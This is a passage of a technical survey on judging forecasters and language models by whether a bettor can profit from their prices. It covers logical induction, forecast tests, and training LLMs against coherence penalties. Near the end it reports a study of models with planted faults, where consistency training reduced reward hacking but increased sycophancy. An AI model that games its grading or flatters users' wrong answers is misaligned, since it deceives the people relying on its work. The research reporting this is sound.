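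A calibrator tuned once on old questions lacks the guarantee of defensive forecasting because it doesn't adjust to new outcomes, so a bettor can profit if the frequencies change. A service that updates its prices after every outcome could have the full guarantee if its developers put a defensive program between the model and the public. No continuous bettor whose strategy was built into the program could then profit, even if the model produced random numbers. An evaluator who wants to know what the model contributes should test its original forecasts as well as the adjusted ones, and include some bettors whose information played no part in the tuning.

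A frozen model also makes it easier for an evaluator to demand a complete theory. A human expert can't say what they would have forecast after every possible history, but an evaluator can run a model on invented histories as easily as on the real one. A series of 20 yes-or-no questions has about a million possible histories, so in practice the evaluator would have to choose a sample.

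## Limits on the bettor's computing power

About one in ten odd nine-digit numbers is prime. A language model that can't do the arithmetic might therefore answer 0.1 when asked whether any such number is prime. If an evaluator draws the numbers at random, these forecasts are calibrated, and a bettor who knows only the overall frequency gains nothing by betting against them. But a bettor with a computer can work out each answer in a fraction of a second, and has 20 times the starting capital after about nine questions. A bettor who can only check whether each number is divisible by 3 can rule out a third of the numbers and raise the chance for the rest to 15%, and needs about 69 questions to make the same gain.

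These bettors have the same capital and face the same prices, but differ in how much they can compute. A bettor with no computing limit would profit whenever a forecaster expressed uncertainty about a calculation, as with the digit of π, so the forecaster could avoid losses only by being certain of the right answer.

### Why full coherence asks too much

This requirement of certainty follows from the definition of coherence. If one statement implies another, a coherent forecaster can't give the first a higher price than the second. In mathematics, "1 + 1 = 2" implies every provable statement, so, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, a coherent forecaster must be at least as sure of a true claim about a distant digit of π as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

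Full coherence is hard to check even for claims about ordinary events. The linear program for finding the best Dutch book needs a list of possible worlds, and 100 unrelated claims allow about 10³⁰ possible worlds. Dragonevskiy cites earlier proofs that checking full coherence is NP-complete, which means that a fast general method would also solve a large family of problems for which computer scientists believe no fast method exists. For example, if a forecaster gives a long logical formula a price of 1, the price is coherent only if some combination of facts makes the formula true. Deciding whether such a combination exists is the best-known NP-complete problem.

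Being coherent can be much easier than checking coherence, so Dragonevskiy goes too far in concluding that a forecaster with limited computing power can be coherent only up to a point. A forecaster could describe a single possible world and give every claim a price of 1 if it is true there and 0 otherwise. If one such world is easy to find, computing the prices takes little work and they are fully coherent, though useless. Staying coherent while using the evidence is harder.

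Some kinds of question are also easier to price than others. *Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers* (2025) shows that computing prices in one type of market is at least as hard as counting the solutions to an NP-complete problem. But the paper also gives a fast way to approximate prices for bets on whether a quantity will fall within an interval.

### The logical induction criterion

Logical induction keeps the ban on exploitable prices but limits the bettors' computing time. The exact criterion has four parts.

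1. *Prices.* On each day n, a computer program gives a price between 0 and 1 to every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic.
2. *Proofs.* Another program publishes a growing list of proved sentences. On day n, it might list every theorem of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, that has a proof of at most n characters.
3. *Bettors.* Each day, a bettor submits a rule that turns the prices so far, including that day's, into purchases and sales. The stakes must change continuously with the prices, and the time needed to produce the rule for day n may grow only polynomially with n.
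4. *Exploitation.* A world is plausible on day n if it assigns true or false to every sentence, obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and agrees with the list of proofs so far. The bettor's holdings have a value in each plausible world. The bettor exploits the prices if these values, taken over all days and all plausible worlds, have a lower limit but no upper limit.

The prices meet the criterion if no such bettor exploits them. Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence of prices with this property a logical inductor.

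Suppose the program always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50, and the proof appears on day 10. A bettor who buys one ticket a day has spent 4.50 by day 9 and could still lose it all, because worlds in which the sentence is false remain plausible. From day 10, every ticket is worth 1, so the bettor is 5 ahead that day and gains another 0.50 each day after. The bettor exploits the prices because the possible loss never exceeds 4.50 while the gain grows without limit.

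A bettor can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves or refutes. Suppose a bettor buys ten tickets on one sentence at 0.20 each and ten on another at 0.30 each, paying 5 in total. If someone then proves that at least one of the sentences is true, the tickets are worth at least 10 in every plausible world, even if the axioms never determine which one is true.

The criterion also forbids some gains that aren't guaranteed. Suppose the axioms can't refute a sentence, but its price falls towards 0. A bettor can buy one ticket when the price drops below 1/2, another below 1/4, another below 1/8 and so on, spending less than 1 in total. In plausible worlds where the sentence is true, the total value of these tickets grows without limit. The price of such a sentence must therefore stay above some positive number. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues call this property non-dogmatism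 in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017).

### Building prices that nobody can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues construct a logical inductor in four steps.

1. *List the bettors.* Pair every possible computer program with every possible polynomial time limit. A program that fails to produce a valid rule in time makes no bets that day. Every efficient bettor appears somewhere on this list.
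2. *Limit their losses.* For each bettor and each whole number b, make a copy that shrinks its bets whenever it might otherwise lose more than b in a plausible world. If a bettor's possible losses are limited, some copy of it never has to shrink a bet.
3. *Pool them.* Give the copy of bettor k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b). The pool can then lose at most the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b, which is 2. If any one bettor could exploit the prices, its gains would eventually outweigh everything the others could lose, so the pool would exploit them too. On day n, the pool includes only the first n bettors, which keeps the calculation finite.
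4. *Set the prices.* Choose prices at which the pool gains almost nothing in any world.

The zero-stake argument would be enough for the last step if there were only one event, but the pool trades many sentences at once, and its stake on one can depend on the prices of others. The construction therefore uses Brouwer's fixed point theorem. By this theorem, any continuous rule for moving the points of a cube within that cube leaves at least one point where it was. The rule here adds the pool's stake on each sentence to that sentence's price, then limits the result to between 0 and 1. At a point that doesn't move, for each sentence, the pool makes no bet, buys tickets for 1, or sells them for 0, so it can't gain in any world.

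The program searches through fractions until it comes close enough to such a point to limit the pool's gain on day n to at most 2^(−n). These gains add up to less than 1 over all time. The pool therefore can't exploit the prices, and neither can any bettor on the list.

### What a logical inductor learns

The criterion is only about profit, but many other properties follow from it. Each proof describes a bettor who would get rich if the property failed.

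The price of every sentence converges to a limit. If a price kept moving from below 0.4 to above 0.6 and back, a bettor could gain at least 0.2 each time by buying low and selling high. A similar argument shows that the limiting prices are fully coherent.

A logical inductor also learns patterns long before proofs confirm them. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms can't prove this in general. For each input n, the sentence "the output is 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down, but proving it means running the program, which might take millions of days. A bettor can profit by buying a ticket when the day's sentence costs less than 0.99, waiting for the proof and repeating. To stop the bettor from profiting this way indefinitely, the price of the nth sentence on day n must approach 1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning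 to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

If no efficient method can predict certain distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 0.1 while the digit is unknown. The guarantee of calibration, meaning that sentences priced at 0.5 are true about half the time, is weaker. Suppose sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and every sentence in a group is true if one unpredictable digit is even and false otherwise. The right price for each sentence is 0.5, but after a group of a billion true sentences, at least 90% of the sentences priced at 0.5 so far have been true. The theorem therefore guarantees only that if the frequency of true sentences at a given price converges, its limit is close to that price.

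As a logical inductor confirms more and more cases of a true general claim, such as "every even number has this property", its price for the claim isn't guaranteed to approach 1. We might want this guarantee, but no computable method can provide it together with coherence in the limit.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, suggests using such prices to help programs decide whether to cooperate. Two programs that can read each other's source code may cooperate if each can prove that the other will. When neither has found a proof yet, a logical inductor's price for "the other program cooperates" gives each a degree of confidence to act on.

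### Why no finite record can test the criterion

A finite record can't show whether a language model meets the criterion. Suppose a forecaster prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.01 for a million days and then switches to a logical inductor's prices. Any bettor's gains from the first million days are finite, and no bettor can gain without limit afterwards, so the forecaster meets the criterion. A forecaster with a flawless record could still fail it by starting to contradict itself tomorrow and never stopping.

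Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate, for every provable sentence and every margin, a waiting time after which the price will always be within that margin of 1. Such a program could be used to decide which sentences have proofs, and no program can do that.

The polynomial time limit also excludes no bettor who makes a finite number of bets. If a test has 500 questions, for example, a program with a built-in table of answers can look them up instantly, however long they took to work out.

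The construction is also impractical as a forecaster, because it finds prices by brute force and simulates more bettors every day. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which no computer can carry out exactly. The theory's basic idea of consulting many experts, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity is still common in practical statistics. The comparison is a good reason to study logical induction, but it doesn't provide a test for any particular model.

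### A version with numbers in it

An evaluator can replace the criterion "no efficient bettor gains without limit" with a finite one by specifying a class of bettors, a capital threshold and a deadline. For example, the new criterion might be that 1,000 listed programs, each allowed one second of computing per question, do not turn a shared capital of 1 into 20 within 500 questions.

The evaluator should fix the set of betting programs before drawing the questions, so that nobody can build the answers into them. As before, splitting the capital among the programs adds few questions. If only one of 1,000 programs can recognise primes, it needs about 30 questions instead of nine, and with a million programs it needs about 52. Using more programs mainly adds computing time, because every program must run on every question.

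*Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) offers another way to define the class of bettors. The evaluator lists algorithms, called distinguishers, for telling real outcomes from outcomes simulated using the forecasts. The paper shows how to turn these distinguishers into calibration tests, which bettors can carry out.

Ville's inequality applies to mathematical questions, even though their answers are already fixed, if the evaluator draws the questions at random. For a bettor who can check only divisibility by 3, a randomly drawn number that is not divisible by 3 has a 15% chance of being prime. The test is then whether the prices are right given what the bettor can work out.

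The number of questions limits how small an error the test can find. Claims that need a proof also need a deadline, after which the evaluator returns the stakes on any that are still unsettled.

The evaluator must also decide how much computing to allow the bettor. If the bettor has the same time and tools as the model, a profit shows that the model could have used them better. If the bettor has far more, a profit may show only that better forecasts were possible with more computing. A price of 0.1 on every nine-digit number is reasonable for a model that must answer at once, but not for one that can run a short program first.

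### Bettors who combine a few claims at a time

Dragonevskiy instead limits each set of bets to at most k logically related claims. With k = 2, the bettor can trade a claim against its negation or a rewording of it. With k = 3, the bettor can also compare "A and B" with A and B separately, or check a single step of reasoning. Larger values of k allow longer chains of reasoning.

For any fixed k, the computation needed for checking grows only polynomially with the number of claims. The table's figures for 100 claims are upper limits because the evaluator can skip sets of claims that no logical rule connects.

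| Claims the bettor may combine | Sets to check | Possible worlds per set |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,950 | 4 |
| 3 | 161,700 | 8 |
| 4 | 3,921,225 | 16 |
| 5 | 75,287,520 | 32 |
| All 100 | 1 | about 10³⁰ |

A forecaster can pass against bettors who combine a few claims and still fail against bettors who can combine one more. Suppose an election has three candidates, and a forecaster gives each a 0.5 chance of winning. Any two of these prices add up to 1, which is possible if the third candidate has no chance, so a bettor limited to pairs finds no contradiction. But a bettor who sells one ticket on each candidate, paying 1 if that candidate wins, collects 1.50 and pays out at most 1. Contradictions that involve more claims can be smaller. With eleven candidates priced at 0.1 each, any ten prices are coherent, and selling all eleven tickets guarantees a profit of only 0.10, or about 0.009 per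 ticket.

Checks on single steps also say something about long arguments. Define the doubt about a claim as 1 minus its price. Suppose an argument has n steps, each using the previous conclusion and up to m other premises, and the doubt about each of those premises is at most ε. If the prices satisfy the rule for each step to within δ, Dragonevskiy proves that

final doubt ≤ initial doubt + n(mε + δ).

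For example, if the starting claim and the one extra premise at each step are each priced at 0.99, and δ is 0.005, the doubt after ten steps is at most 0.01 + 10 × 0.015 = 0.16. The conclusion must have a price of at least 0.84.

Dragonevskiy also describes overconfidence in a conclusion as something a bettor can exploit. The inequality doesn't establish this, because it sets only a minimum price. A conclusion may be true for reasons unrelated to the argument, so a forecaster can coherently price it higher than the premises support. A bettor can exploit the high price only if other logical rules set a maximum.

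### Quick tests that are hard to fool

Computing limits also weaken Sandroni's result that an ignorant forecaster can pass any ordinary test. His proof shows that a suitable random strategy exists, but not that anyone could calculate it in a reasonable time. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006) describes tests that run quickly but for which this calculation would be extremely hard.

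One of their tests treats the series of outcomes, each 0 or 1, as a coded message containing a number and a proposed list of its prime factors. If the list is wrong, the forecaster passes. If it is right, the evaluator calculates the probability that the forecaster gave to those factors once the number was known, and fails the forecaster if this is below 5%. The test is fast because multiplying the factors and checking that they are prime is easy.

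A forecaster with the correct probabilities fails at most 5% of the time. Each number has only one correct list of prime factors, so the forecaster fails only when an event happens that it correctly gave less than a 5% chance.

To guarantee that it passes, an ignorant forecaster must also pass when the correct factors always follow the number, so it must give them a probability of at least 5%, whatever the number is. Anyone could then use the forecaster to factor numbers, by drawing each outcome at random from its forecasts and feeding it back as if it had happened. Sixty attempts would have about a 95% chance of finding the factors. Much of modern cryptography relies on the belief that no ordinary computer can factor large numbers quickly.

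Another of Fortnow and Vohra's tests is even harder to fool. A forecaster that could always pass it without knowledge could solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. PSPACE includes all the NP-complete problems.

These results don't contradict defensive forecasting, in which a forecaster quickly finds a price at which a known bettor gains nothing. A bettor has to stake before each outcome, so it would need to know the factors in advance to profit from them. The factoring test only has to check the factors afterwards, so a quick test of the whole record can catch forecasters that an equally quick bettor can't profit from.

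However, the factoring test has little direct use. Records of rain or elections don't contain the factors of large numbers, so nearly every forecaster would pass.

Computing limits can also stop a forecaster from being well calibrated on every possible sequence. *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard* (Hazan, 2012) shows that a fast forecaster that kept a smoothed measure of calibration error low enough on every sequence could be used to find approximate Nash equilibria quickly. These are combinations of strategies in a game from which no player can gain much by deviating alone. Computer scientists think a fast method for finding them is unlikely to exist.

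### Learning part of the truth

The method behind logical induction also works outside logic. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) applies it to a sequence of observations that may be too complicated for any forecaster to describe fully. An incomplete model describes some features of the observations and leaves the rest open. Formally, it is a set of probability distributions that includes every mixture of its members.

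Suppose the observations are bits that come in pairs, and the second bit of each pair always copies the first. The first bits may follow any pattern, or none. A standard Bayesian forecaster needs hypotheses that each give a probability to every bit, and all of them may be wrong about the first bits. Kosoy proves that a forecaster can still learn the copying rule, so its probability that the second bit will match the first approaches 1.

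The proof gives each incomplete model its own bettors, whose bets are favourable under every distribution the model allows. If the second bit of each pair always matches the first but the forecaster prices a match at 0.9, a bettor who stakes everything on a match each time has more than 20 times the starting capital after 29 pairs.

Another incomplete model describes a noisy sensor with three possible readings, each of which always has a probability of at least 0.1. If the forecaster prices one reading at 0.02, a bettor who buys tickets on it gains at least 0.08 per ticket on average, whatever the sensor is measuring.

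The forecaster chooses prices at which the bettors together make no net profit. No bettor with a finite budget can then make an infinite profit, so the errors they exploit must fade away. The method works for any list of incomplete models, even an infinite one, and it forecasts the whole future sequence, not just the next observation.

Kosoy does not consider computing time, and the guarantee concerns only the long run, so this forecaster is no more practical than a logical inductor. But evaluators can use its bettors to test whether a language model has noticed that two quantities always move together, and they don't need a theory of either quantity to do so.

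### Claims that may never be settled

Some claims have no date on which everyone will know the answer. A ticket on "Bob will die" can pay 1 when he dies. A ticket on "Bob is immortal" can pay 1 immediately, on condition that the holder returns the money if Bob dies. But no single event could settle the claim "someone is immortal", because proving it would take forever, and so would ruling it out if new people keep being born.

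One idea is to revalue the ticket each day using the cases checked so far. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, show how this can fail. For example, the claim that there is a largest whole number is false, but it holds among the numbers up to 100 or any other limit, so its ticket would be worth 1 every day. They also prove that no computable rule for updating such values can work for every claim, once the claims include those with four alternating layers of "there is" and "for every".

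One proposal uses a game to settle bets on claims that the players cannot check directly. The holder of a ticket on "there is a number such that..." may exchange it for a ticket on any finite list of cases. The holder of a ticket on "for every number..." must accept a finite list that an opponent chooses. The two continue until they reach a claim they can check. For example, if the holder of a ticket on "there is a largest whole number" names 100, the opponent replies with 101. The remaining claim is that 100 is at least as large as 101, which is false, so the ticket pays nothing.

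Logical induction handles such claims using proofs from chosen axioms. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh object that this doesn't explain why anyone should trust those axioms, or specify how the price of "there is a number with this property" relates to the prices of individual cases. The second objection is only partly right. Once the list of proofs shows that a particular case implies the general claim, a logical inductor's prices must come to reflect that implication. But the price of the general claim can stay above the price of every finite list of cases. The same gap keeps the inductor's price for a true claim about all numbers from approaching 1.

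The game's ticket price reflects the chance of winning as well as the chance that the claim is true, so a ticket may be worth very little if an example exists but nobody can find it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh accept this drawback and connect it to constructivism, the view in the philosophy of mathematics that proving something exists requires being able to construct it.

An evaluator testing a language model can avoid the game by asking a question with a date, such as whether anyone will publish a proof of a conjecture by 2030. But this is a different question from whether the conjecture is true, and a model could sensibly give the conjecture a probability of 0.9 and a proof by 2030 a probability of 0.3.

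## Training language models against bettors

A developer can use a bettor's guaranteed profit as a penalty while training a model. Unlike ArbitrageForecaster, which corrects prices after the model has answered, training changes the model itself, so the effect might carry over to questions the bettor never traded.

### Turning profit into a penalty

Training changes a model's weights in small steps that reduce a number called the loss. Dragonevskiy builds the loss from three parts:

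loss = task loss + λ × guaranteed profit + μ × (p − t)².

The task loss penalises wrong answers to ordinary factual questions. The last term is a Brier penalty on claims whose truth is known, where p is the model's price and t is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. The numbers λ and μ set the weight of each penalty.

In the linear program for the best Dutch book, raising the price of event i by a small amount reduces the bettor's profit by bᵢ times that amount, where bᵢ is the number of tickets bought. A training step that reduces the profit therefore raises the prices of tickets the bettor buys and lowers the prices of those the bettor sells.

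The training in Dragonevskiy's experiments used only bettors who trade two tickets at a time, so short formulas replace the linear program for computing the guaranteed profit per unit of stake. This profit is |p + p′ − 1|/2 when a claim costs p and its negation costs p′, and |p₁ − p₂|/2 when the same claim costs p₁ in one question format and p₂ in another.

Neither formula depends on whether the claim is true. The table shows four ways to price a true claim and its negation. The last column uses the weights from the main experiment, λ = 0.3 and μ = 0.5.

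| Price of the true claim | Price of its negation | Guaranteed profit | Average Brier penalty | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.085 | 0.088 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row ranks last of the four when judged by profit alone, although only the last row is more accurate. Adding the Brier penalty moves it to second place. The two penalties don't conflict at the optimum. If a model can't distinguish among claims that are true 70% of the time, it minimises its average Brier penalty by pricing each claim at 0.7 and its negation at 0.3, and those prices are coherent.

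### Experiments on a small model

The first training experiment, E-A1, left out the Brier penalty. Dragonevskiy fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B for 1,000 steps each, one with the task loss alone (the control) and one with the task loss plus the bettor's profit, weighted at λ = 1. Each version had four runs with different random seeds. The tests used new claims, as well as questions that required the model to chain together comparisons stated in the prompt.

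Training against the bettor cut its median profit on negations from 0.237 to 0.003. But in two of the four runs, the model's answers no longer tracked the truth, and they were no better than chance on chained comparisons. Another run was about as accurate as the control, scoring 85.5% on facts and 97.5% on chained comparisons, so training for coherence did not always reduce accuracy.

Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse. In one, every price was 0.5. In the other, the prices were extreme and consistent with one another but no longer tracked the truth. A bettor looking for contradictions can't profit from either kind, though one who knows the answers can.

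E-A1b added the Brier penalty, reduced λ to 0.3 and used ten seeds per version. The penalty did not apply to claims about fictional things, for which 0.5 may be the honest answer. Every 200 steps, Dragonevskiy scored each model on separate validation questions, and kept the checkpoint with the best combination of high accuracy and low bettor profit.

| Measure | E-A1 control | E-A1 with bettor | E-A1b control | E-A1b with bettor and Brier penalty |
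|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit on negations | 0.331 | 0.003 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Mean profit between formats | 0.094 | 0.043 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on facts | 86.2% | 78.9% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy on chained comparisons | 95.0% | 70.4% | 94.0% | 91.4% |

E-A1b met every criterion that Dragonevskiy had recorded beforehand in dated files, though not in an outside registry. Eight of the ten runs were stable, the minimum required. Of the remaining two, one had deteriorated and the other narrowly missed the accuracy limit for chained comparisons.

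Four more runs used the Brier penalty with λ back at 1 and averaged 85.0% on facts and 95.1% on chained comparisons, so the lower λ doesn't explain the recovery. However, E-A1b, unlike E-A1, also selected the best version during training. This could have discarded collapsed versions, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the Brier penalty.

In both experiments, the control was much more accurate on facts than the original model but less coherent on negations. Fine-tuning on correct answers alone can therefore make contradictions worse.

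### A learned bettor and a larger model

The bettors in E-A1 and E-A1b had information about which claims were logically related. In ordinary text, a bettor would have to work this out. In E-A2, the bettor was a small neural network, again tested with the 1.5B model and four seeds. The network divided its stake among eight pairs of claims. Four pairs were logically related, and four were decoys that offered no guaranteed profit, such as a claim paired with the negation of an unrelated one. The network's only inputs were the prices and surface features such as shared words.

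The network learned to put about 75% of its stake on genuine pairs, up from about 50% at the start. The model trained against it met every criterion, with a median negation profit of 0.000, a mean profit between formats of 0.041 and 83.6% accuracy on facts. But the model answered only 73.5% of the chained comparisons correctly, about the same as the original model and far below the E-A1b result. The criteria didn't cover those questions, so meeting them didn't rule out a loss of ability elsewhere.

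The other half of E-A2 used the exact bettor on the 7B version of Qwen2.5, with the weights from E-A1b. The median negation profit fell from 0.118 to 0.000, and the profit between formats fell from 0.059 to 0.030, just short of the required halving. The model failed the accuracy criterion because one of the four runs got only 51.3% of facts right, and it failed the stability criterion because another run narrowly missed the limit.

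Dragonevskiy later tried a lower λ of 0.15 and, separately, a higher μ of 0.8, with two runs each. None of the four runs collapsed, and their accuracy on facts was between 76% and 80%. Four runs are too few to show that the problem is solved, but they suggest that developers must adjust the balance between the penalties for each model.

### What the bettor contributes

A Brier penalty can improve coherence without any bettor. If training pushes the price of a true claim towards 1 and the price of its negation towards 0, their sum moves towards 1. E-A3 therefore included a version of the 1.5B model trained with the Brier penalty but no bettor.

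| Training | Median profit on negations | Mean profit between formats |
|---|---|---|
| Task loss only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Task loss and Brier penalty | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Task loss, Brier penalty and bettor | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The Brier penalty alone cut the profit on negations by a factor of 2.4, and the bettor cut it by a further factor of about 80. Between formats, the entire improvement came from the bettor. This fits the two-author argument that a model needs a training term that compares the prices of a claim across contexts.

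Dragonevskiy also tried correcting the original model's prices to agree with each other, without training, but this didn't reliably improve accuracy. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs of a claim and its negation, and fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs that stated the same claim in two ways.

The results were similar on a second model family. In six runs with Phi-3.5-mini, a 3.8B model, training against the bettor halved the profit between formats and raised accuracy on facts from 77.6% to 82.2%. The median profit on negations fell from 0.086 to almost exactly 0, but the mean fell only from 0.221 to 0.076. Reporting only the median would therefore hide the remaining failures. The highest possible profit on a negation pair is 0.5, so a mean of 0.076 could arise if the model contradicted itself completely on about 15% of pairs and was perfectly consistent on the rest.

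### Why low exploitability is not enough

E-A3 also re-examined the untrained models from E-A0, the earlier measurement of contradictions across formats. Dragonevskiy measured how extreme their prices were with the formula

1 − H(p)/H(0.5),

where H is the entropy of a yes/no event with probability p. The result is 0 for a price of 0.5, about 0.53 for 0.9, about 0.92 for 0.99, and 1 for a price of 0 or 1.

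The 7B model, whose median profit had been almost zero, scored close to 1 almost everywhere, while the 1.5B model's scores were mostly between 0.3 and 0.7. At least part of the 7B model's apparent coherence therefore came from near-certainty. SmolLM3-3B's prices were more sensible, as they were much more extreme for claims about real things than for claims about fictional ones.

Near-certain prices satisfy many rules of probability automatically. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) found the same problem with a 30B Qwen model on two-step questions, such as where the director of a certain film was born. Telling a model who the director is should not lower its confidence about the birthplace. The Qwen model's stated confidences broke this rule on only 4.9% of questions, but nearly all its confidences were close to 1.

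Matta and colleagues also measured confidence by sampling 16 answers and counting how many agreed. These confidences broke the rule on 31.0% of questions, although some of the violations may be noise from the small samples. Yet they separated right answers from wrong ones far better than two methods that asked the model to assess a single answer. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, sampling scored 0.825 and the other two scored 0.559 and 0.596, so a measure can break the rule less often and still be less informative.

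Dragonevskiy calls the entropy measure "informativeness", but it reflects only how extreme the prices are. Detecting both kinds of collapse requires known answers, as the table shows for a set of claims, half of which are true.

| Prices | Guaranteed profit | Entropy measure | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 or 1, coherent but unrelated to the truth | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
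| 0 or 1, always correct | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

The entropy measure can't distinguish the second model from the third, but resolution and the Brier score can. Anyone who reports low exploitability should therefore also report informativeness, measured on questions with known answers.

### Other proposals for training

Andrews proposes using the full linear program as a training penalty but ran no training experiments. He suggests having a second model propose new sets of questions based on where the first model's answers have contradicted each other. He also suggests describing each problem in several ways, so that contradictions between wordings count too. Andrews and Sarkar add that the program gives an exact reward for a set of answers, which may be less noisy than a reward estimated by another model.

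Andrews also extends the idea from probabilities to choices. For example, a model could divide a budget among several goods at different prices, and the penalty would depend on how far its choices are from fitting any stable set of preferences. He stresses that such penalties can't be the sole aim of training, because a coherent model may still have terrible beliefs or goals.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a broader case for training models on the relationships between their answers. They describe three methods: making consistency a strict requirement, adding a weighted penalty, as Dragonevskiy does, or moving the model towards the nearest consistent set of answers. They warn that a model might avoid contradictions by becoming overly cautious. To prevent this, they propose also training for accuracy or helpfulness, or limiting how far the model drifts from its original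 behaviour.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) uses both remedies. It trains a Qwen model to revise forecasts from GPT-5.1. The training loss combines the Brier score, violations of logical rules and the squared distance from the original forecasts. The model's input is a group of related questions, with GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning for each. The table compares the trained model with other methods on ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026.

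| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of sums | Change in violations of ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Moving to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Language model without this training | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The last two methods removed every violation but were less accurate than the trained model, and the untrained language model made the forecasts worse. Without the reasoning, the trained model's improvement in Brier score shrank to 2.7%. The trained model sees all the related forecasts together, so it corrects GPT-5.1's contradictions but doesn't make GPT-5.1 itself more coherent.

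A model can also be inconsistent when it answers the same question repeatedly. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, found that a model's probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers, although its own answers gave it no new evidence. A bettor who knew the direction of the drift could buy early and sell later at a profit on average. Fine-tuning with a penalty for drifting greatly reduced the drift without lowering accuracy.

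Even a proper score can encourage uninformative answers. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, trained an 8B model to answer open-ended questions about future events and state its confidence q. The Brier reward was 2q − q² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one. If an answer has a chance c of being right, the best confidence is q = c, which gives an average reward of c². At that confidence, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.0025 on average, hardly more than the zero for answering "Unknown" with zero confidence.

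The model trained on this reward gave that empty answer about 40% of the time. Adding 1 point for each correct answer raised the value of the 5% guess to 0.0525, and the share of empty answers fell to about 4%.

### Separate bettors for the audit

As with defensive forecasting, a low profit for the bettor used in training is weak evidence that the model is coherent in general. A learned bettor may also earn little because it is bad at finding contradictions. Dragonevskiy therefore requires that a fixed linear program, not the bettor used in training, perform the audit. The rule should also exclude bettors whose profits helped select the final version, as happened in E-A1b.

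An exact program is not independent enough if it checks only the kinds of bets used in training. The audit needs different bets, and how different depends on how far the effects of training carry over to other bets. The table shows Dragonevskiy's evidence, with medians for negations and means for the other patterns.

| What was new in the test | Model | Profit against control | Profit after training against the bettor |
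|---|---|---|---|
| Claims, with familiar sentence patterns | Qwen 1.5B, E-A1b | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Chains such as "A is higher than B, and B than C" | Qwen 1.5B, E-A1b | 0.020 | 0.0015 |
| "A and B" compared with A and B separately | Qwen 1.5B, E-A1 | 0.118 | 0.069 |
| A different Russian phrase for negation | Phi-3.5-mini | 0.126 | 0.0052 |

Dragonevskiy had predicted, from the hierarchy of bettors who combine k claims, that training on pairs would not help with patterns of three claims. The results on chains contradict this, since the bettor's profit fell below even the 0.0036 it made against the original model. The results on "A and B" are less favourable. The bettor's profit against the original model was already 0.070, so training against the bettor only prevented the damage that ordinary fine-tuning caused.

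With the new negation phrase, the trained Phi model remained far more coherent than the control, but the median profit against it was several hundred times the 0.0000076 measured with the familiar phrase. Part of what the model had learned was therefore specific to the wording. All of these tests used sentences built from templates, so they don't show whether the improvement extends to ordinary text.

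Chandak and colleagues found that training on outcomes alone also reduces contradictions, which adds some support for transfer. Yuan and colleagues tested new events but used the same three kinds of logical rule as in training, so their results don't show that the improvement extends to other rules. Pres and colleagues hope that consistency will generalise as instruction-following does, but they offer this as a possibility to investigate.

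Another reason to vary the audit is that a model may repeat the same error however a question is worded. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven kinds of consistency training to 108 models with deliberately planted faults. The training generally reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is graded. But it usually increased sycophancy, in this case agreeing with a user's wrong answer to a mathematical problem. These methods didn't use betting penalties, but a bettor looking for contradictions would also miss an error that a model repeats in every format, because a consistent error offers no guaranteed profit.

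A developer should therefore set aside some logical rules, phrasings, languages and topics before training and use them only in the audit. The audit should also include bets on real outcomes, because training away contradictions can prevent Kato's certificates from detecting miscalibration.
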